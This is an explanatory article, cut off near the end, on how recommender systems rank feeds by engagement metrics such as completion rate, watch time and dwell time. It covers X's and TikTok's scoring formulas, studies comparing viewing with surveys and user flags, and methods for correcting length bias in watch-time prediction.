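# Completion Rates and Other Engagement Metrics as Targets for Recommender Systems, and How They Fail

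## What are engagement metrics, and how does a feed rank by them?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large stock to show one person, and puts them in order. On YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, the result is a feed, a list of videos, posts or articles that the service assembles afresh for each user. Most large services order their feeds mainly by predictions of what each user will do with each item, such as clicking it, watching it to the end, liking it or replying. Engagement metrics are measures of these actions. Services use them as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for roughly what people want from a feed or get out of it, because they cannot measure that directly.

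Ranking by predicted engagement replaced simpler arrangements, mainly the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Instagram and Twitter (now X) made the change in 2016 and Reddit made a similar one in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper came out of a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven large platforms. Much of what outsiders know in general terms about engagement ranking comes from documents like this.

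### What a service counts

Cunningham and colleagues define engagement as an action that a user takes on an item. Clicks, likes, comments and shares either happen or do not, while other actions are measured by amount. Watch time is how long a user spends watching a video. Dwell time is how long a user spends on a post or article before moving on, which a phone can record even if the user never touches the screen.

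Completion rate can mean the share of an item that a user watches or reads, or the share of users who reach the end, and people often confuse the two. If five of ten viewers watch a 60-second video to the end and the other five leave after six seconds, the average watch time is 33 seconds, the average share watched is 55%, and 50% of viewers finish. If all ten had left after 33 seconds, the first two figures would be the same, but no viewers would have finished.

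The share watched can also exceed 100%, because short clips loop and viewers may let them replay. *Beyond a Scalar* (Zhou, 2026), a paper on predicting watch time, therefore treats "overplay" and completion as separate outcomes. An item's length also distorts all of these figures, an effect known as duration bias. For example, a ten-second clip is easy to finish but yields little watch time.

Services also collect measures other than engagement. Retention is whether and how often users come back, which companies track as daily active users or sessions. A quality score, such as a clickbait score, rates an item regardless of who is viewing it. In an item-level survey, users answer a question about one item, such as whether it was worth their time. In a user-level survey, they answer questions about the whole service or their own attitudes. User controls include following an account and muting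 a word, and Cunningham and colleagues also count blocking, reporting and "see less like this". Inside a ranking system, controls are less distinct from engagement, because a model can predict that someone will press "not interested" just as it predicts that they will press "like".

### One request through a feed

X's For You feed is the easiest to understand because the company publishes code for it. X released a first version in January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, promised monthly releases with notes for developers (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). The description published with the May version sets out the feed's stages (X, 2026).

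When a user opens the app, the system loads their recent history of likes, replies, shares and so on, along with the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two places. One component keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from followed accounts. The other searches posts from everybody else using two neural networks. One network turns the user and their history into a list of numbers, the other does the same for each post, and the component retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's (those with the highest dot product). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of the code as it stood in August 2026, puts the combined total at a few thousand candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

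Next comes prediction. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, takes in the user's history and a candidate post and estimates the probability of each of fifteen actions. Eleven of them X treats as good or neutral signs:

- liking, replying, reposting, quoting and sharing;
- clicking the post, opening the author's profile, playing a video and enlarging a photo;
- dwelling on the post, and following its author.

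The remaining four are pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. X built the model so that a post gets the same predicted probabilities whatever other candidates are in the batch. The company also says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature, so engineers no longer specify what makes a post relevant. Instead, the transformer learns from engagement histories what predicts engagement, and the system treats that as relevance.

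The system then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total. That total is the ranking score. In symbols,

score = Σ (weight of action *i* × predicted probability of action *i*).

Unwelcome actions carry negative weights, which lower a post's ranking. In the August version, the 50 top-ranked posts go through a final check that removes deleted posts, spam and gore, and the feed shows 35. The extra posts are there to replace any that the check removes.

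Other companies use the same basic method. Cunningham and colleagues write that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, though the full algorithm often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. The predictions Meta lists in *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* include how long a user will spend looking at a post. For video, *Facebook Video AI system* adds predicted watch time and the likelihood that the user will hide or report the clip.

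### What the weights decide

The New York Times columnist Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, published a simplified version of TikTok's score in 2021, taken from an internal document for employees:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Each P is the predicted probability that the user will do one of three things: like the video, comment on it, or play it at all. E(playtime) is the expected playing time, an average over everything the user might do. Each V is the value the company assigns to one unit of the outcome next to it. The document also names four goals for the algorithm ("user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value"). None of them appears in the formula, so TikTok's beliefs about them can enter it only through the Vs.

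The same expected watch time can describe very different outcomes. An expected forty seconds may mean that the user will almost certainly watch for forty seconds, or that they are equally likely to watch for eighty seconds or swipe away immediately. Zhou objects that most existing systems pass only the average to the later stages of ranking, where the chance of completion can't be recovered from it, and proposes passing on a compact description of the whole distribution. This would improve the predictions but would not settle how much each predicted outcome should count.

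For example, suppose item A has a 10% chance of a like and 20 seconds of expected play, while item B has a 2% chance of a like and 40 seconds. Each second of play has a weight of 1, and we ignore the other terms.

| | Chance of a like | Expected play | Score if a like weighs 100 | Score if a like weighs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 10% | 20 seconds | 10 + 20 = 30 | 40 + 20 = **60** |
| Item B | 2% | 40 seconds | 2 + 40 = **42** | 8 + 40 = 48 |

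B ranks first with the lower like weight, and A ranks first with the higher one. The order flips at a weight of 250. Both rankings use the same predictions, which could be perfectly accurate. More data on likes and plays would make the 10% and 40-second estimates more precise, but no amount of it can determine how many seconds of viewing a like is worth. Someone at the company has to make that value judgement.

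A company can choose the weights by experiment, trying many sets and keeping the one after which the most users come back. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often want to do this but that there is no consensus on how. Experiments that are large and long enough can test only a small part of the possible combinations. Estimates from ordinary usage records are more precise, but unobserved differences between users and between sessions bias them. Even if the search succeeded, someone would still have had to choose return visits as the thing to maximise.

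X's code shows such choices in unusual detail. The May description states which weights are positive and which are negative but gives no figures. In August 2026 X released the parameters as well, in a codebase 10 to 15 times larger than before, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot relayed in *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Commenters on Slashdot pointed out that outsiders cannot confirm that the live service runs the published code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the model by then made about sixty predictions, with weights that included 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report. Each predicted second of dwelling had a weight of 0.004, and a separate yes-or-no prediction of whether the user would dwell at all had a weight of zero.

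With those constants, a like predicted with certainty adds as much to the score as 125 seconds of dwell time. If we treat playing time in the example above as dwell time, A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.17. B ranks higher whenever a like is worth less than 250 seconds. This calculation uses only two coefficients, and the real system has many other terms, so it doesn't predict what X would show anyone.

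Each weight multiplies the *predicted probability* that one viewer will take an action. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. If the model gives a viewer a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like term contributes 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and the report term contributes −234 × 0.0001 = −0.0234, so the two nearly cancel. People easily misread the weights as the relative values of actions a post has already received. Dividing 234 by 0.5 gives 468, and the claim soon spread that one report cancels 468 likes. Social Media Today repeated a similar claim that a copied link is worth 40 times a like.

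Comments in the code give a second reason for the large numbers: rare actions need bigger weights to affect the result. In a plain calculation of expected value, a rare action should contribute little because it will probably not happen. Scaling it up is a decision that rare actions should influence the order anyway, so the published weights are not a direct measure of what X values.

After computing the sum, X adjusts the ranking using further settings that people at the company chose. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author (the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on to a floor of 25%) and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It can also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, and it reorders the list to keep near-identical posts apart.

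The weights also change over time. Twitter published an earlier ranking formula in 2023 and had already changed the file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* appeared. For the current system, Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* traces the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, when a like weighed 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged, so the larger negative weight does not necessarily mean a harsher penalty. If a like weighed 0.5 in the August version, the penalty fell from about 86 likes to about 79. In October, Musk said that X was working on better predictions of how long people view a post and which posts they read from beginning to end. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm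 Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), X has not explained how much influence those predictions will have relative to the existing ones.

### Four senses in which a metric can be a target

Statements such as "the platform maximises watch time" are ambiguous, because companies set targets in several places at once. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four.

| Level | What it is | Typical measures |
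|---|---|---|
| Company goal ("topline objective") | An overall figure that a team or the whole company works towards | Daily active users, revenue, how often users see posts that break the rules |
| Team goal ("holdback objective") | The combined effect of a team's changes, usually over 6 to 12 months, against a holdout group | Change in impressions, daily active users or quality |
| Launch test ("launch objective") | The results of an experiment, usually of one or two weeks, that inform whether a new feature goes live | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
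| Term in the ranking score ("value function objective") | A prediction about one user and one item that helps to order the feed | Predicted click, predicted quality |

A holdout group is a set of users the company keeps on an older or simpler version of the service to measure the effects of its changes. An impression is one showing of one item to one user.

The metrics can differ between levels. An executive whose company's overall goal is daily active users may truthfully deny that it aims at watch time, while a critic correctly points out that predicted watch time is the most heavily weighted term in the ranking score and does most to determine what people see. The levels are also measured over different periods. An effect that takes three months to build up will not show in a two-week launch test, so a change that is good for the team's yearly goal can fail the test that decides whether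 it ships, and a harmful one can pass.

Completion rate can be used at any of these levels. In the ranking score, it is a prediction about one person and one video. A launch test instead measures the average over millions of viewings, which can rise simply because the new version shows shorter videos.

### From clicks to watch time

The best-known case of a company replacing one engagement metric with another is YouTube's 2012 change, which it explained to creators in a post titled *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Until then, search results and suggestions had favoured videos that drew views. A video could do well by attracting clicks, even if viewers quickly abandoned it. The post gives suggestive thumbnails as an example of how to attract those clicks. The revised system favoured videos that increased the time a viewer would spend on YouTube, across the next view and later ones.

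This was a different target from completion rate. Some creators had already shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each. In the post, YouTube told them this would not help, because what counted was a video's contribution to a longer viewing session. Others had made their videos longer to collect more minutes, and YouTube warned them that longer videos are harder to sit through and may lose viewers.

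According to a later account by YouTube, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, clicks fell in the short run after the change, but retention rose in the long run. YouTube would have rejected the change if its launch test had measured only clicks.

The post's main justification is that when people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". YouTube adds that more viewing means more engaged audiences for creators and more revenue for its partners. Inferring happiness from minutes watched relies on revealed preference, which is what a person's choices and actions suggest they want. Stated preference is what a person says they want when asked.

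The argument is a sound criticism of clicks. A click comes before the viewer has seen the video, so it can only reflect what they expected from the title and thumbnail, whereas each further minute of viewing comes from someone who has seen some of the video and kept watching. The inference that viewers who stay longer are happier is weaker, and the post gives no independent evidence for it. The post reports that total viewing time rose immediately and kept rising, and that the average view grew longer. These figures show that the new system increased watching, but they would look the same whether viewers had found better videos or had found it harder to stop, and the post mentions no survey that could distinguish the two.

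## What does finishing a video or an article tell you about the person who finished it?

YouTube's case for watch time assumed that people who keep watching are happier with what they have found. Checking this requires other evidence about the same viewers, such as likes, complaints or survey answers. Several companies have published such comparisons, most of them in 2025 and 2026. On the whole, they suggest that viewing behaviour is evidence of whether a person wanted a video, but weaker evidence than one might expect from how heavily feeds rely on it.

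### The case for the signal

Each time a service shows a video, it records how much of it the user watched, with no extra effort from the user. Other evidence, such as survey answers and complaints, is scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese short-video service Kuaishou attaches a satisfaction question to about 0.5% of video views, and that users respond to fewer than 2% of those questions, so fewer than one view in 10,000 yields an answer. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,601 Kuaishou users who had all flagged at least one video during a month in 2022. Even in this group, 60% flagged fewer than one in every thousand videos they saw.

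Some feeds have also removed the click. In YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, the next video starts when the user swipes, so users don't choose it from a list. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google engineers about Shorts, says that systems of this type rely heavily on watch time and the share of each video watched. Academic work often uses these measures too. For example, *FlexRec* (2026) measures interest by the share watched and describes this as common practice.

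Completion, like watch time, is harder to get by trickery than a click. Publishers were already making this argument in 2017. In Digiday's *‘Views can happen by accident’*, an executive at CNN's video brand Great Big Story said that its completion rates of 70% to 80% on YouTube did "not come by accident". The publishers had a commercial reason to say so, since several of them used these figures to attract sponsors. Still, completion is better evidence that someone chose to keep watching than the three-second "views" Facebook was counting at the time, though it doesn't show that they were glad they did.

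### Completion compared with likes, surveys and complaints

An early paper, *A Data-driven Study of View Duration on YouTube* (Park, Naaman and Berger, 2016), examined 1,125 random videos, using YouTube's public figures for average viewing time, and 1,814 viewings by 158 people who had installed a browser extension. With each video's length and age accounted for, each standard deviation increase in likes per view (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with people watching 9.4 percentage points more of the video in the first sample and 4.8 in the second. People also watched about two percentage points more for each standard deviation increase in negative comments in both samples. Positive comments showed no consistent pattern.

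These likes and comments came from the audience at large, so the study shows that well-liked videos tend to keep people watching, but not that a particular person who finished a video liked it. The relationship was also weak. Without length and age, the researchers' models explained only 13% and 18% of the variation in the share watched.

Li and colleagues compared Kuaishou users' behaviour with the same users' answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", which they could answer with satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. Users showed significantly stronger behavioural signals than their own average on videos they marked "satisfied", and significantly weaker ones on videos they marked "dissatisfied". This supports engagement metrics, but the question appears only after seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses everyone who swiped away at once. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues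 (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, avoided that gap by surveying users of a large social media platform about randomly chosen videos, including ones they had skipped. The survey asked whether users would return for similar posts, and its 63,708 answers contained information that engagement signals did not.

According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Facebook asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests and compared the answers with its existing rules for inferring interest. Of the videos the rules marked as interesting, 48.3% matched the viewer's interests (precision). The rules identified 45.4% of the videos that did match (recall) and classified 59.5% of all videos correctly.

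These three figures imply that roughly 390 of every 1,000 surveyed videos matched the viewer's interests. The rules correctly marked about 180 of those as matches and wrongly marked about 190 of the other 610. So a marked video had a 48% chance of being a match, compared with 39% for a video picked at random. Meta calls the rules "heuristics" without listing the signals behind them, so these figures don't show how well watch time alone predicts interest. When Meta then trained a model on the survey answers, with the ranking system's existing predictions of user actions among its inputs, precision rose to 63.2%, so the old rules had evidently missed some of the information in those actions.

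Two other comparisons are less favourable to viewing time. Before a user sees a Short, the model built by Chang and colleagues scores that showing on how much the user will consume, how actively they will respond, and whether the response will be positive or negative. Videos that users went on to like scored 1.7 to 2.0 SD higher on the positive-or-negative score than videos that drew explicit negative feedback, but the two groups scored about the same on consumption. The large gap is expected, because the engineers designed that score to detect the direction of a response. The lack of a gap in consumption is more informative, although people who press either button are a small and probably unusual minority.

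De Toni and colleagues found something similar in the Kuaishou data. The share of a video that users watched had the same distribution whether or not they flagged the video as unwanted, with many viewings near zero and another cluster near the full length. Flagging takes several taps, and watch time would rise if the video kept playing meanwhile. De Toni and colleagues also suggest that people may inspect a bad video more closely before they report it. They note that average viewing rose from 0.5 to 10.7 seconds for videos that users saw twice and flagged only the second time. But it rose to nearly the same level, from 2.7 to 10.5 seconds, for videos that users saw twice and never flagged, so the increase is weak evidence of closer inspection before flagging.

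Behaviour is a more reliable guide to the topics that interest a person than to their interest in a single video. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that infers a list of interests from a user's activity and lets the user correct it. The system normally displays an inferred interest only if at least three past events support it. In a study, 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests and called about 88.5% of them accurate. Topics that users had viewed without any personal interest made up 41% of the rejected interests, or about 5% of all those rated.

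The same paper compares Instagram videos that matched a user's declared interest with other videos recommended to the same group of users. Users liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others. Yet they spent 10% less time on each matching video and were slightly more likely to skip it within three seconds. A feed ranked by dwell time instead of likes would therefore favour the other videos. The comparison is descriptive, and the two sets may have differed in length or other ways.

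### How a service infers that someone has read an article

A video player can log the second a viewer leaves. There is no such record for an article, so publishers estimate completion from indirect measures. Scroll depth is how far down the page the reader got. Active time counts only the seconds when the page is in front and the reader has recently scrolled, tapped or moved the mouse. Expected reading time is the word count divided by an assumed reading speed.

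Neither scroll depth nor time spent reliably shows whether someone read an article. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word article should take four minutes. A person who scrolls straight to the comments in 15 seconds has a scroll depth of 100% but has spent only 6% of the expected time. A person who opens the article and then answers the phone for four minutes has spent all of the expected time but may have read only one paragraph. A publisher that requires both a deep scroll and enough active time will exclude both of these people, but it will also exclude a fast reader who took in the whole piece in 90 seconds and include a slow reader who reached the end confused.

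Interest in dwell time as an alternative to clicks grew in the mid-2010s. Park and colleagues cite *Beyond Clicks*, a 2014 paper by Yi and colleagues on using dwell time to personalise content at Yahoo, and describe how Facebook used time spent on linked pages to identify clickbait. Facebook reasoned that people who click a headline and come straight back have probably not found what the headline led them to expect. Publishers have also used estimates of reading. The Financial Times has tracked what it calls "quality reads", and Medium has paid writers according to reading time.

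If most people read whole articles, time on the page should rise closely with length. *Analysis of User Dwell Time by Category in News Application* (2019) found that it did so only partly. The correlation was 0.55 or more for politics and sport but below 0.25 for technology, so the same number of minutes may mean different things in different sections of one news app. The study also looked at articles on which readers had spent very little time. Many were short, such as a report that one candidate had won a mayoral election, which a reader can take in fully within seconds. The author judged that about two-thirds of these pages might have satisfied their readers, but did not ask the readers themselves.

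### Finishing without wanting, and wanting without finishing

The mayoral report is a false negative. The reader leaves quickly because the article has already told them what they wanted to know. Chang and colleagues list "quick satisfaction" among the possible meanings of a short watch, alongside low interest and a search for something else. Someone who wants to know how to reset a router will close the video once the router restarts. Reference works are a more extreme case, since people may consult a dictionary or a medical handbook for decades without finishing it, and a better index lets them find what they need while reading even less of it.

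False positives have more varied causes. People may finish a clip only to see an outcome withheld until the last second, even if that outcome disappoints them. Irritation can also keep people watching, which would fit Park and colleagues' finding on negative comments, though we can't tell from the data whether the annoyed commenters were the ones who stayed. A video may also play to the end while the viewer is cooking, driving, asleep or otherwise not paying attention. Some viewers want to stop but find that they can't. A short clip may end before a bored viewer leaves, which is one reason length distorts these metrics. Conversely, a viewer who wanted more has no way to show it, and models of "counterfactual watch time" are meant to estimate how long that viewer would have kept watching.

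A service could catch some of these errors by logging more, such as whether the phone's screen was on or whether a reader scrolled. Logs are much less useful for separating suspense from pleasure, since viewers feeling either one sit still and watch to the end. To tell them apart, the service needs viewers to report how they felt about the video. *EEG-SVRec* (2024) describes a laboratory dataset that includes such reports. Participants watched sessions of 20 to 30 short videos while sensors recorded brain and heart activity, and afterwards rated every video on six scales. These include immersion, interest and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the experience was), so a gripping clip that the viewer did not enjoy could score high on immersion and low on valence.

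### Time spent on things people did not want

*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines responses between interest and rejection. It defines "hesitation" as uncertainty about whether an item is worth the effort. Hesitation leads to "tolerance" when a person continues out of initial curiosity and ends up feeling that the item wasted their time. An ordinary log would record both as engagement.

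The research began with two surveys, with 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the first, 94% of respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated or annoyed, or that their time had been wasted, when they spent a long time on something before realising it did not interest them. About 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform if this kept happening. The respondents came from a Chinese community for software developers. People also often predict that they will quit a service and then stay, so the surveys are better evidence that the experience is common than that it drives people away.

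Zou and colleagues then looked for tolerance in usage records, including those of about 26,000 Kuaishou users. They counted a viewing as tolerance if the person watched a smaller share of the video than they usually did. Users who watched smaller shares in one week were more likely to watch fewer videos in the next. This measure is narrower than the experience described in the surveys. It also assumes that watching a larger share indicates interest, which is the question here. A person who resentfully sits through an entire video counts as interested, and a person who gets an answer in ten seconds and leaves happy counts as tolerant.

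The online experiment is stronger evidence because it changed what people saw. A Chinese video-streaming platform had been training its ranking model to treat every click as a success. In the test, a click counted as a full success only if the user watched more than their usual share of a video. Clicks with less viewing counted as rejections in one version and as weak successes in another, with less weight the further the viewing fell below the user's norm. Each version ran for seven days in two groups of 80,000 users.

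| Clicks followed by below-average viewing | Change in next-day retention | Change in time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as rejections, group 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Treated as rejections, group 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Treated as weak successes, group 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Treated as weak successes, group 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The daily results were noisy, ranging from −1.82% to +2.70% for retention in group 3 alone. Still, retention rose on 21 of the 28 days across the four groups, so the improvement was probably real, if small. Zou and colleagues interpret the drop in time as less wasted effort, which is plausible, but they did not ask users how they felt. The experiment shows more clearly that adding information about the share watched made a click-based system better at bringing people back, so completion was a more useful signal than clicks, even though it misclassifies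 some viewings.

### Users who train the feed

All these comparisons treat viewing as a reaction to the video. But many users know that the service tracks their viewing, and some choose what to watch to influence their future feed. They have reason to think this works. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) used automated sessions to compare leaving every clip after three seconds with watching clips on a chosen topic for longer. Watch-time differences of between 3 and 60 seconds produced large and lasting changes in what YouTube recommended.

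Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, give a simple model of the behaviour. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way is best at that moment. A strategic user chooses a way of responding that maximises the total benefit over a series of items,

U(item 1, response 1) + U(item 2, response 2) + … + U(item *T*, response *T*),

where U is the benefit to the user and each response affects which items come later. Suppose that watching a cat video is worth 2 to someone now, but they believe it will replace ten later videos worth 1 each with cat videos worth nothing to them. If they watch, they get 2 in total. If they skip it, they get 10. The strategic user skips a video that they would have enjoyed, and the log records a lack of interest. The user's belief about the algorithm does not even have to be true for this to happen.

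To test whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues recruited 750 participants to use a music player they had built. It drew every song at random from the same pool, so only the instructions differed. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and the other half expected only to help the researchers learn about people's tastes in general. On average, those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have sampled songs quickly to give the system more feedback, so a recommender would have been wrong to treat a short listen as a sign of dislike.

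The researchers also varied what they told participants about the algorithm. Participants who were told that it would pay more attention to likes and dislikes used those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that it would pay more attention to listening time. The message about listening time had no significant effect on average listening time. There was weak evidence that it made listening times more uneven, as if people lingered on some songs and cut others short, but this effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests. People may find it easier to influence the algorithm through likes than through how long they listen. If so, completion is harder for users to manipulate than likes are, which is a modest point in its favour. Using likes this way also complicates the Instagram comparison, because people who have just declared an interest may like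 matching videos partly to get more of them.

The experiment was short and artificial, but nearly half the participants said they did similar things on real services. Some reported using private browsing, keeping separate accounts for different moods, or ignoring content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it. Cen and colleagues also cite a model by Haupt and colleagues in which users exaggerate the ways their tastes differ from other people's, which affects minorities in particular.

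Users sometimes also act on behalf of others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence someone else's feed. The paper models campaigns to boost material that participants think an algorithm is suppressing. Its recommender infers each person's tastes from those of similar people and keeps only the strongest patterns, so it can lose a small group's preferences altogether. If enough mainstream users engage with a niche item more than they want to, the pattern becomes strong enough for the system to keep, and the small group gets better recommendations. If the boost is too large, however, the system will treat the campaigners as members of the group. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, such a campaign improved recommendations for the readers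 it was meant to help and barely affected overall accuracy, but the simulation assumed that 80% of the readers who favoured popular books would take part.

In this model, the campaigners' extra activity also raises total engagement. A company that judged its recommender by that total would count the protest against its algorithm as an improvement.

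## How does length distort completion rate and watch time, and can it be corrected?

In January 2017 Facebook's News Feed began giving "percent completion", the share of a video that a person watched, more weight for longer videos. Bapna and Park (2017), in *Updating How We Account For Video Completion Rates*, explained that Facebook took a high share as a sign that the person found the video compelling. But finishing a long video is a bigger commitment than finishing a short one, so counting the two equally would penalise longer videos. Facebook expected the change to help longer videos that people spent time on reach slightly more users, and some shorter videos to reach slightly fewer.

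The announcement doesn't give the weights, and it isn't obvious what they should be. Setting them means deciding how much of a ten-minute video a viewer must watch for it to count as much as finishing a 15-second one. Researchers, many of them at Chinese video companies and universities, have since tried to work this out from viewing records.

### Opposite errors

Suppose one person watches all of a 15-second clip, 45 seconds of a one-minute video and three minutes of a ten-minute video. Suppose we also know how long people usually watch videos of each length and how much their watch times vary (the standard deviation, or SD).

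| Length | Watch time | Share watched | Usual watch time at this length | SD at this length | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 15 seconds | **100%** | 12 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.75 |
| 60 seconds | 45 seconds | 75% | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | **1.0** |
| 600 seconds | **180 seconds** | 30% | 200 seconds | 100 seconds | −0.2 |

The share watched ranks the videos short, middle, long. Watch time ranks them long, middle, short. The last column compares each viewing with others of the same length:

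score = (watch time − usual watch time) ÷ SD.

By this measure, the one-minute video ranks first because the person watched it for one standard deviation longer than people usually do. The ten-minute video ranks last because the person watched it for three minutes, slightly less than people usually do.

Real viewing records show the same opposition. Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *DVR*, examined data from WeChat Channels, the short-video service inside the Chinese app WeChat. Longer videos had a higher average watch time, but viewers watched a smaller share of them on average. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that average watch time rose almost linearly with length on both WeChat Channels and Kuaishou.

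Arithmetic accounts for much of this distortion. Unless viewers replay it, a 15-second clip can get at most 15 seconds of watch time from each of them. A viewer who decides against a video after five seconds has watched 33% of a 15-second clip but less than 1% of a ten-minute video.

### What happens when a feed ranks by watch time

Zheng and colleagues trained seven standard recommendation models to predict watch time on WeChat Channels, then used viewing records to measure how long people had watched each model's top picks. They also tested a rule that ignored the user and always picked the longest videos. The rule achieved a total watch time of 202.9, compared with 117.4 for random picks. Six of the seven models scored between 201.6 and 206.1, and the seventh scored 158.5. Even in the best model, personalization therefore added less than 2% to the watch time achieved by picking the longest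 videos.

The models were also not much better than chance at avoiding videos that people abandoned within two seconds. Random picks included 3,850 of these videos, and the models' picks included between 3,515 and 3,568. In a related test of two models, 60-second videos, the longest in the dataset, made up more than half of each model's recommendations, while videos under 20 seconds made up less than 1.5%.

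Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) report in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* that the video service Kuaishou showed its users progressively more long videos over 11 months. They attribute this to the company's goal of raising watch time and to a feedback loop in which showing more long videos gives its models more data from long videos to learn from. They withhold the absolute numbers, and the trend alone can't rule out other causes, such as creators uploading longer videos.

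Quan and colleagues argue that long videos also tire people. On WeChat Channels, the last video people watched before leaving the app tended to be longer than the others. But this would happen even if length had no effect on when people leave. A phone call at a random moment is as likely to interrupt one ten-minute video as forty 15-second clips combined, so long videos will be over-represented among the last ones watched.

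### Where to draw the line for a successful play

Some recommendation models learn from yes-or-no labels, so the company has to decide which viewings count as successes. Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra studied this choice in *Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms*, using a week of data on 41 million users and 14.5 million Hindi-language videos from ShareChat, an Indian social media company. A rule requiring users to watch more than 50% of a video favoured short videos, while one requiring more than 20 seconds favoured long videos. In the example above, the 50% rule would accept the 15-second and one-minute videos, and the 20-second rule would accept the one-minute and ten-minute videos.

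One of their alternatives requires the watch time to exceed log(1 + length). With natural logarithms, the threshold is 2.8 seconds for a 15-second clip and only 6.4 seconds for a ten-minute video, so the rule does little more than exclude people who leave almost at once. Another alternative gives each viewing a continuous score:

score = √log(1 + watch time × percentile).

The percentile ranks a viewing by watch time among all viewings of videos of the same length, rounded to the nearest second. The score therefore rewards both minutes watched and watching for longer than is usual for a video of that length.

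A model trained on the continuous score retrieved 41.3% of the videos users liked the next day, compared with 39.4% for one trained on the 50% rule. The labels' correlation with whether users came back was only about 0.09 after one day and 0.12 after seven. Both figures correspond to less than 2% of the variation in return visits. Saket and colleagues tested everything on past data and say the labels still need a live trial.

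They also found that the choice of label changed which subjects the system recommended. Their continuous score led to more news and politics than the 50% rule did, and videos in those categories tend to be long. A service that adjusts for length may therefore change how much news its users see without intending to.

Quan and colleagues accounted for length in their evaluation by comparing lists with the same total running time rather than the same number of videos. On this measure, their own method raised viewing by 1.81% on one dataset and 11.32% on the other. But when running time is fixed, total watch time is just the share watched multiplied by a constant, so the comparison, though it seems fair to short videos, is effectively measuring completion again. At the rates in the example, ten minutes of 15-second clips would yield 600 seconds of viewing, ten minutes of one-minute videos 450,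 and the single ten-minute video 180.

### Comparing each viewing with others of the same length

Zheng and colleagues call the standardised score in the table Watch Time Gain. To compute it, they sort videos into narrow bins by length, then take the average and standard deviation of all users' watch times in each bin. A score of zero means someone watched for the average time for videos of that length.

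They then trained recommendation models to predict this score instead of seconds watched. They removed length from the models' inputs, but a model could still infer it from other information, such as a video's category. To prevent this, they added a second network that estimates a video's length from the predicted score, and trained the main model to make those estimates inaccurate.

Using Watch Time Gain as the target made the recommendations much more balanced across video lengths. In one model's recommendations, the share of 60-second videos fell from 52.3% to 18.5%, while the share of videos under 20 seconds rose to about 8.6%. With the second network added, the average Watch Time Gain of the same model's top ten picks rose from 0.02 to 0.13 on WeChat, which is expected because the model was trained to raise it. The number of those picks that people had abandoned within two seconds is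 a better test, and it fell by about 7% on WeChat and 10% on Kuaishou, a real but modest improvement. Zheng and colleagues did not run a live trial.

The method assumes that the average viewing is worth the same at every length. If people get more out of ten-minute videos than 15-second clips, Watch Time Gain erases the difference, because the average score in every bin is zero by construction. The averages also depend on what the service has been showing. If a feed has been showing long videos to people who don't want them, those people will leave early and pull down the average for long videos. A mediocre long video will then score well by comparison.

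### Better predictions of watch time

Zhan and colleagues regard only part of length's influence as a distortion. Their method, D2Q (short for "duration-deconfounded quantile-based"), starts from a causal diagram with four arrows:

- user → watch time;
- video → watch time;
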